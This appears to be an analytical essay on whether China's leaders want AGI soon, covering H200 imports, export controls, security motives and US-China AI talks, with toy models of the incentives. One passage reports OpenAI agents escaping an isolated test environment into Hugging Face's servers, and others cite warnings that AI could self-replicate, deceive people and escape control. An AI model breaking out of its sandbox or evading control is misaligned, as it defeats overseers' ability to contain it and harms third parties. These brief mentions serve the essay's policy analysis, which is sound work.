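A year later, Beijing was only slightly more willing to allow purchases of the more powerful H200. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July 2026 that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would have to say how many chips they wanted and why. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the total might stay below 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck"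 while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

The first deliveries arrived in August. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters.

If that number is right, Beijing was giving up a lot. An H200 has about the same maximum computing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would have added roughly 30% to the two million or so H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, and could have supplied several training clusters of 100,000 chips each. A state that wanted AGI as fast as possible would buy every chip it could, including these, which were already at the border.

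The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips may be too high. At the late-2025 price of about 2 million yuan per server, that many chips would be worth about $22 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia may instead have sold many of the chips earlier or not counted them as sold. Even 200,000 chips would have increased China's computing power by about 10%.

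Keeping chips out of mainland China also doesn't stop Chinese companies from using them. James reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Until November, a Chinese laboratory could train a model in Malaysia while its parent company bought Huawei chips for customers at home. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. Some of that lost revenue would come from customers unconnected to China, but the forecast suggests that chips abroad were far more important to Chinese companies than licensed sales to China.

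Officials were therefore restricting only one of several sources of computing power. They had also let some of the smuggled chips through customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

### The case for a longer race

A leadership that badly wants AGI could still refuse American chips if it expects the race to take a long time. Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund their next designs, and programmers won't write good software for Huawei's processors if everyone uses Nvidia's. If Chinese laboratories come to depend on Nvidia's H200 and Washington then cuts off supply, they will have lost years they could have spent learning to work without it.

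An invented example shows when this strategy makes sense. Suppose Chinese factories make chips with 100 units of computing power this year. Their output doubles in any year they have the home market to themselves, but grows by only half in any year they face American competition. American imports would add 150 units a year for as long as Washington allows them.

| Total computing power after | China buys only its own chips | China also buys American chips | Washington ends sales after two years |
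|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 years | 300 | 550 | 550 |
| 3 years | 700 | 925 | 850 |
| 4 years | 1,500 | 1,413 | 1,450 |

Buying American chips gives China more computing power for the first three years, even if Washington ends sales after two. By the fourth year, protecting Chinese chipmakers gives it more. Leaders who think AGI could arrive within three years should buy the American chips, while those who expect a contest lasting a decade or more should protect their own industry. Beijing's refusal to buy is therefore better evidence that it doesn't expect the contest over AGI to be decided soon than that it doesn't want AGI.

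The example assumes that more customers let Chinese factories grow faster. Epoch AI's estimates cast doubt on this, because the main limits on Huawei's production are memory and manufacturing equipment. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, H200 imports would take few sales from it. Beijing would then have lost little by letting in the 600,000 chips for training and keeping inference for Chinese processors, which was roughly its reported plan in July.

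China's government may have had other reasons to hold back. Officials may really fear hidden back doors in American chips. They may also have wanted something to offer Trump, who was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Or the ministries may have disagreed. All these explanations still imply that the people who decided placed little value on a few extra months of frontier training.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

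A government that can't get enough chips for AGI will look much like one that doesn't want AGI soon, at least from outside. Both will fund few enormous training runs, praise practical applications and encourage efficient models. Seeing China do these things therefore hardly helps an observer tell whether its government can't get enough chips or doesn't want AGI soon.

The leadership's behavior is more informative when it has a choice. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leadership wants AGI soon. If such a leadership would hold back licensed H200s with probability 0.2, and a more patient one with probability 0.6, seeing the chips held back should lower the estimate to 25%. The argument for a longer race weakens this conclusion. If it raises the 0.2 to 0.4, the estimate falls only to 40%. The observer's answer therefore depends heavily on how convincing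 self-reliance is as a strategy for reaching AGI.

Other choices can help too, especially those that don't depend on what Washington sells.

| Choice | If leaders want AGI soon but lack chips | If leaders are in no hurry | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept foreign chips | Take nearly all of them | Take enough to meet business needs | Beijing took a small part |
| Who gets the chips in China | One or two laboratories | Companies in many industries | Mostly many users, but some clusters are large |
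| Whether laboratories may publish their models | Less often as models improve | Still freely | Beijing still encourages publication |
| How to use new Chinese chips | Mainly for frontier training | Mainly for applications | Too early to tell |

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Outsiders might not see a secret project, especially if it used smuggled chips. A country that is seven months behind gives up little by publishing its models, because the leader already has something better. A large cluster can switch between training and serving ordinary customers. But if all the evidence pointed the same way for several years, a chip shortage would no longer be a good explanation.

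Under the November rule, Chinese laboratories have lost much of their access to chips abroad, so the chips in Hong Kong are worth more to them than before. How China's leadership handles those chips is now an unusually good test of whether it wants AGI soon. If it does, it would admit the chips quickly and give most of them to its strongest laboratories. If it leaves them in storage or sends them to cloud companies across the country, the case that it wants AGI soon will be weaker. The test only works if American conditions on the chips still allow Chinese companies to use them.

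It would be easier to judge what China's leaders want if Washington relaxed the controls for several years or Huawei overcame its production limits. The leaders would then have enough chips for both frontier training and wide adoption, and they could no longer blame the shortage if they neglected one of them.

### Do the controls make Beijing more or less likely to race?

Supporters of the controls argue that fewer chips mean less frontier AI in China, whatever its leaders want. IFP, an American think tank, opposes selling China powerful chips such as Nvidia's B30A. It argues that Huawei can't meet demand because of the controls on manufacturing equipment, and that Beijing will reserve part of its market for Chinese chips even if Nvidia is free to sell there. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 even when Washington had approved them, which supports the second claim.

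Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued the opposite, that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. When Kessler defended the H200 rule in January, he similarly said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument would have been stronger before October 2022, because Chinese companies then relied on Nvidia and had little reason to doubt its supply. After Washington showed it would cut them off, allowing sales again could not restore their confidence in the supply.

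Opponents can also argue that the controls make Beijing more eager to compete. This may be true of chips, where the controls have made self-reliance more urgent, but it is less clear for AGI. If the controls had convinced Chinese leaders that the country with the most computing power would soon dominate the world, they should have been desperate for H200s in 2026.

The controls could even make officials less worried about better models, if scarce chips slow the loss of office jobs and so lead to fewer protests. But a shortage severe enough to protect many jobs would also leave laboratories with less computing power to build those models.

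How well the controls work depends on when AGI becomes possible. If AGI takes enormous computing power and becomes possible by about 2030, China will probably still be short of chips, and the controls could delay AGI there even if its leaders decide they want it urgently. If AGI isn't possible until the 2040s, the controls may matter less, because Chinese factories will have had about two decades to replace the technology the US restricted in 2022.

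## Does competition with the United States outweigh the risks at home?

Competition with the United States gives China's leaders a strong reason not to slow AI development unilaterally, and they show no sign of doing so, even though official warnings about losing control of AI have become blunter. Competition gives them a weaker reason to race for AGI. Whether racing makes sense for them depends mostly on how likely they think China is to succeed and whether they expect the United States to build AGI anyway.

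### Military and cyber advantage

Xi has long hoped that AI would let China's armed forces modernise faster. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes his aim as taking the People's Liberation Army through several stages of modernisation at once instead of one after another. Chinese military analysts write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would help a commander control the will of the enemy's top decision-makers.

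Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the fullest recent statement of the security case in a September 2026 article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The article listed six dangers from AI, one of them military. According to etnet, Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example was the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which he thought AI had gone from a supporting part to a "key role" in intelligence and in identifying targets.

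None of that work needs AGI. Software can be excellent at finding missile launchers in satellite photographs without being able to write a letter. The military case therefore mainly supports building strong specialised systems, and it supports AGI only if planners expect a general system to design weapons or plan campaigns better than their own staff.

Cyber security depends more on having the best general models, because models that write software well are also good at finding its flaws. Chen said two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked the start of a new phase in which machines find flaws on an industrial scale and AI attacks AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* quotes his warning that cheaper attacks put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release to the public, so most Chinese engineers could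 not use it to check their own systems.

In cybersecurity, having a model that is even a few months out of date can leave a country exposed. In an invented example, a Chinese power company's software contains 100 undiscovered flaws, and a foreign agency with the newest model finds 40 of them. The company's engineers, whose model is seven months older, find and repair 25 of those 40, leaving 15 that the agency can still exploit. The same delay would matter little to a clothing factory's business. Chinese leaders may therefore want their security services to have the newest models, even if they are content for factories to use older ones.

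Defence and intelligence uses also put very few clerks out of work. A ministry could keep a powerful model for these purposes without offering it to businesses such as call centres. Security and employment goals conflict mainly when the laboratory that built the model wants to sell or publish it, as most Chinese laboratories do.

### Fear of dependence

Chen also listed the danger that other countries will shut China out. He accused unnamed states of using blacklists, technology controls and closed models to keep others from catching up, in the name of national security. He also worried about dependence on foreign AI, since Chinese users who paste sensitive documents into foreign chatbots send the data abroad.

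Party publications acknowledge how much China still depends on other countries for AI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article for a sister magazine of the Party journal *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that China had not yet fundamentally changed its reliance on others for high-end training chips. He added that foreign companies still dominate the main software frameworks for building models, and that the West had produced most of the core theory. He proposed using China's factories and power grid to find a cheaper route than piling up computing power, an approach he called "brute-force aesthetics".

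In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Meng Fanzhe (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, a commentary for the *People's Daily*, noted that safety rules stopped several closed models from helping to analyse the attack, and that Hugging Face's engineers finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they ran on their own machines. Meng concluded that open models make everyone safer. The engineers needed a model they controlled, and an open American one of the same quality would have worked as well. But the incident shows why a government would want a capable model that no foreign company can restrict.

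As with the Nvidia chips that Beijing kept out, the wish for self-reliance may favour patience over speed.

Doubts about whether the Americans are pursuing anything real also weigh against the fear of dependence. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, believes that America's "AI bubble" will burst. Sinification's introduction to his *Encircling the Cities From the Countryside* contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence, which it calls messianic, with the Chinese leadership's preference for specific uses. But it also describes Xi's own belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems as just as messianic. An official who agrees with Di would see little reason to copy American spending on AI.

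### Two meanings of "control"

The Party has worried for years that AI could weaken its control over information. Chinese regulators require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and The Strategist argued in 2024 that such demands, along with strict data laws, were the biggest obstacles to China's success in AI. Chen put political security first among his six dangers. He described "hostile forces" who use faked video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up division. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, said in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that a faked announcement by Xi, for example, could spread quickly and cause chaos.

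Another fear, besides people misusing AI, is that nobody will be able to control the AI itself. The Cyberspace Administration described this danger in the 2025 version of its safety framework, where it also warned of falling demand for traditional labour. It said AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 update, regulators added that AI was becoming better at acting on people's behalf and at deceiving them, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

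Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worries more about superintelligence than about AGI, which he regards as a tool. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he described a superintelligence as more like a living thing, whose thoughts people often could not follow and so could not easily control. A *People's Daily* commentator conducted the interview, which ran under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Zeng is a scientist who focuses on safety, and the newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own. Still, state media gave prominence to a Chinese argument for going slowly.

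A ruling party that allows no rival organisation has particular reason to fear the second kind of lost control. A superintelligence that pursued its own aims would be a rival the Party could not arrest or co-opt. An obedient one would be dangerous too, because it would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, perhaps a general or the founder of a private company. Party leaders could respond by not building such a system, or by making sure that they gave the orders. The second response leads to more state supervision of the laboratories, but not necessarily to slower research. Chen asked for such supervision when he called for stronger Party leadership over AI.

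Officials who share Yang's view would worry less. He wrote that AI has no independent consciousness and is an extension of human abilities. On that view, leaders should fear bad operators far more than AI itself. He also warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgements.

### Musk's warning in Beijing

Elon Musk may have warned senior officials at a meeting in China in 2023 that if they built a superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the Party. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, gave this account in a CNBC interview. Supporters of an international agreement like the story because it suggests that self-interest alone could persuade the Party to hold back.

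The account of the officials' reaction is hearsay, since Tegmark was repeating what Musk had told him, and both men wanted governments to take the danger seriously. Musk told a similar story in public that summer, which makes it more likely that he gave the warning, but that is still his own account. He also had a car factory in Shanghai, which gave him good reason to describe his hosts as thoughtful. The officials might have looked grave out of politeness to a foreign investor.

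Chinese policy at the time gives the story little support. The Politburo had mentioned both AGI and its risks a month before Musk visited at the end of May. In the next important decision on AI, in July, regulators loosened their draft rules on generative AI, which does not suggest that Musk's warning had frightened anyone powerful.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a much starker warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The term usually means very fast recursive self-improvement. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading, the phrase may refer to fast progress in general rather than machines that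 improve themselves.

Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk (danger to humanity's survival) the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The article did not call for slower development.

Both readings can be right. As with Cai Fang's article on income distribution, the leadership probably tolerates what *Qiushi* prints but may only be testing the idea. The warning about shared danger also came three days before Xi was to meet Trump, and it suited his wish to present himself as the more responsible of the two.

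The article also followed a series of milder ones. Two days after his speech in Shanghai in July, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, developed his image of AI as a fast horse that must also run steadily. It called stability without speed "stagnation" and speed without stability a gamble. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on the same website, discussed the break-in at Hugging Face. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control entirely, and then Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who holds that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

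Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real, but said the answer was "absolutely not" to refuse to develop or use AI. He blamed the accident on American policy, which he thought left too much to the market, and criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation. He treated the American failure as an argument for Chinese governance rather than a reason for Chinese laboratories to stop.

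A new demand on those laboratories would be the clearest sign of a policy change. None had appeared two weeks after the *Qiushi* article. On 1 December the *People's Daily* carried an essay by the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, Zhang Hongshi (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*. Zhang listed loss of control among the risks and asked for monitoring, auditable records and human backup for high-risk systems. He wanted safety technology to develop in step with AI, but he did not ask for limits on the size or speed of training. As a provincial academic, Zhang does not set policy, but writers in his position usually stay close to the current official position.

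Jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If officials believe the same, they may approve research on self-improvement because they expect it to produce a better tool rather than superintelligence.

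### Catching up first

According to Mint, Beijing wants to match the United States before worrying about doomsday. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told its reporters that they trail American companies by months or more, and that an existential threat seems remote. To explain this, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced, and that Chinese researchers have less of a habit of studying how their models affect society.

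This would change as Chinese models improve. A laboratory seven months behind will soon build a model comparable to Mythos, and its staff will then see for themselves what it can do. Fear of losing control could therefore grow along with China's chance of reaching AGI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down the day before Chen's article appeared. Chen did not mention this, and NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* finds no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. Chen's silence is poor evidence that Beijing rejects the idea. His article also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, so he had probably finished it well before Amodei's post. In any case, Amodei proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, which left China out.

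### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, a dialogue in November and agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November; the foreign ministry "attaches importance" to Trump's term |
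| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and people involved in all military decisions that use AI | Xi urged both countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control |

The incident channel is the firmest result because both governments announced it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The channel could matter if an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid by accident, since Beijing might otherwise mistake it for an attack. But such a channel deals with the consequences of an accident and does not require either side to slow AI development.

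The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, which suggests it is just a new name for AI.

The November accounts leave more room for doubt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails" but did not explain them, and jacquesthibs found that the Chinese record of the meeting adds little. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that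 Xi asked Trump to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Because this was a request and not an agreement, Bessent's version of the military pledge rests on his word until Beijing publishes something similar. Even then, inspectors could hardly check from outside whether an officer had made a decision or only approved what a program suggested.

Neither account mentions a proposal to train models more slowly. In September Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, about twice the seven-month average lag Epoch AI measured. At the summit in Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he and Xi were expected to settle the details of the incident channel a few hours later. After the meeting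 Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips.

Trump also said that China wanted to stop American progress. Xi may well want that, but he has not asked for it in public. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* gives a fuller version of his November remarks, which concern communication, coordination and security risks. In July he had argued for sharing AI more widely, calling for a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a "solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

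Xi would lose little by proposing a joint pause, since Trump would almost certainly refuse and China would look responsible. He has not done so, which suggests some reluctance. He may not want to restrict China's own laboratories, or he may fear that a pause would preserve the American lead. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will not give up its political security or its control of data for an international agreement. Verifying a pause would affect both, because inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres.

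Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, rejects the usual conclusion that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. He called it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Nobody can test his claim while Washington refuses to slow down. The talks show that Beijing is willing to discuss accidents and human control, but not whether it would accept a real American offer.

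### When would a push for AGI pay?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these motives could combine. Suppose the leadership is deciding whether to make an all-out push for AGI. The push costs K and succeeds with probability q. Success brings a gain G in growth and power, but also harm C to stability from lost jobs and unrest. The leadership can avoid a share r of that harm by limiting where companies may use the new AI, which leaves (1 − r)C.

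The United States reaches AGI anyway with probability p. If it does and China has not, China suffers a loss L from trailing.

A leadership that makes no push expects to lose pL. One that does gets G − (1 − r)C if it succeeds and still expects to lose pL if it fails, and it pays K in both cases. Its expected result is q[G − (1 − r)C] − (1 − q)pL − K. Subtracting the result of making no push, which is −pL, gives the value of the push:

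q[G + pL − (1 − r)C] − K

The term in square brackets is the value of success. It includes the benefit of avoiding the loss L, which grows as an American AGI becomes more likely.

Let G = 2, L = 10, C = 9, r = 0.4 and K = 1. These values assume that falling behind would hurt the leadership slightly more than the full stability cost would, and much more than AGI would help it without a rival. With p = 0.5, success is worth 2 + 5 − 5.4 = 1.6.

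| Situation | q | p | Worth of success | Value of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is likely to succeed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | +0.28 |
| China is unlikely to succeed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.52 |
| China is unlikely to succeed, but the US probably will | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 | +0.38 |
| China is likely to succeed, and both countries hold back | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −2.12 |

The first two rows differ only in China's chance of success, q. When q falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected benefit drops from 1.28 to 0.48, while the downside of the push stays at 1. The leadership needs at least a 62.5% chance of success to break even. A chip shortage discourages a race because it lowers q and probably raises K.

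In the third row China's chances are just as poor, but its leaders are surer that the Americans will succeed. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 3 to the value of success, because it makes the loss of 10 30 percentage points more likely if China does nothing. A chance of success of about 22% is now enough to justify the push. Leaders can therefore rationally back a push with poor odds that they would turn down if they thought the Americans were less likely to succeed.

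American predictions of superintelligence could have this effect. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the coming year would have great consequences, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A Chinese official who believed Wang would raise his estimate of p, while one who agreed with Di about a bubble would lower it.

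The fourth row describes a mutual slowdown that the leadership trusts. If p falls to 0.2, success has negative value, because the harm to stability exceeds the gain plus the smaller danger of trailing. In this example, the leaders would not want AGI even if it were free and certain. Graylin could be right about such a leadership if it believed the American promise to slow down.

A proposal from OpenAI could lower p a little. On 1 December its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before a developer crosses each new threshold. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* reports that the company will publish its progress on one measure of model ability to give laboratories a common yardstick. The proposal is not yet binding. If only American companies paused, Chinese ones would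 have time to catch up, which would raise q while lowering p.

Rationing matters as much as either probability. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the push would become worthwhile if r rose from 0.4 to about 0.6. Beijing has held back robotaxis but has little control over office software, so an r of 0.4 may be optimistic for a technology that could do most office work. Leaders could raise r by reserving AGI for the armed forces and research institutes, but they would then give up much of the gain from G.

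### What the model leaves out

The formula has no term for losing control of AGI, the danger *Qiushi* described. Suppose success carried a 10% chance of a disaster that the leaders would count as a loss of 20. That subtracts 2 from the value of success. In the first row, the value of success falls from 1.6 to −0.4, and a push no longer makes sense at any q. In the third row, it falls from 4.6 to 2.6, and the value of the push drops from +0.38 to −0.22. A fairly small fear of losing control can therefore outweigh a large fear of the United States. But an American system could also escape control and harm China, even if China had built nothing. Leaders who expect the United States to succeed anyway should therefore expect their own restraint to protect China less.

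The same difficulty applies to lost jobs. In the model, harm to stability counts only if China reaches AGI itself. But an American AGI could also put Chinese workers out of work, because foreign companies would use it to undersell Chinese ones and Chinese laboratories would copy what they could. If an American AGI did just as much harm, China's own push would add to the harm only in the cases where the Americans fail. With p = 0.5, the harm due to China's push would fall by half, from 5.4 to 2.7, and even the second row would become positive, at +0.29. Competition would then be a reason to pursue AGI and would also weaken the argument from jobs against it.

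The loss from trailing, L, is probably the most important guess. A value of 10 makes sense if the first country with AGI could disable its rival's defences or stay ahead for good, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. If China could instead copy the result within seven months at modest cost, L might be only 2. Success would then be worth −2.4 in the first two rows, and following the Americans would clearly be the better policy. Chen's cyber example supports a high value, while the experience of factories supports a low one, so ministries may disagree in good faith about how large L is.

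The leadership can also fund several lines of research now, as it does in Wuhan and Beijing, and decide whether to push harder later, when q and p are clearer. The risk of waiting depends on how much warning it gets. China would have time to react if the Americans needed years to go from a model that helps researchers to one that replaces them. If that took only a few months, a leadership short of chips could have waited too long.

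Finally, p depends partly on what China does. If American intelligence agencies discovered a Chinese crash programme, Washington would have a strong argument for speeding up and tightening chip controls. The programme would then raise p and lower q. An open push could therefore bring about the American lead it was meant to prevent, which gives even an ambitious leadership a reason to work quietly.
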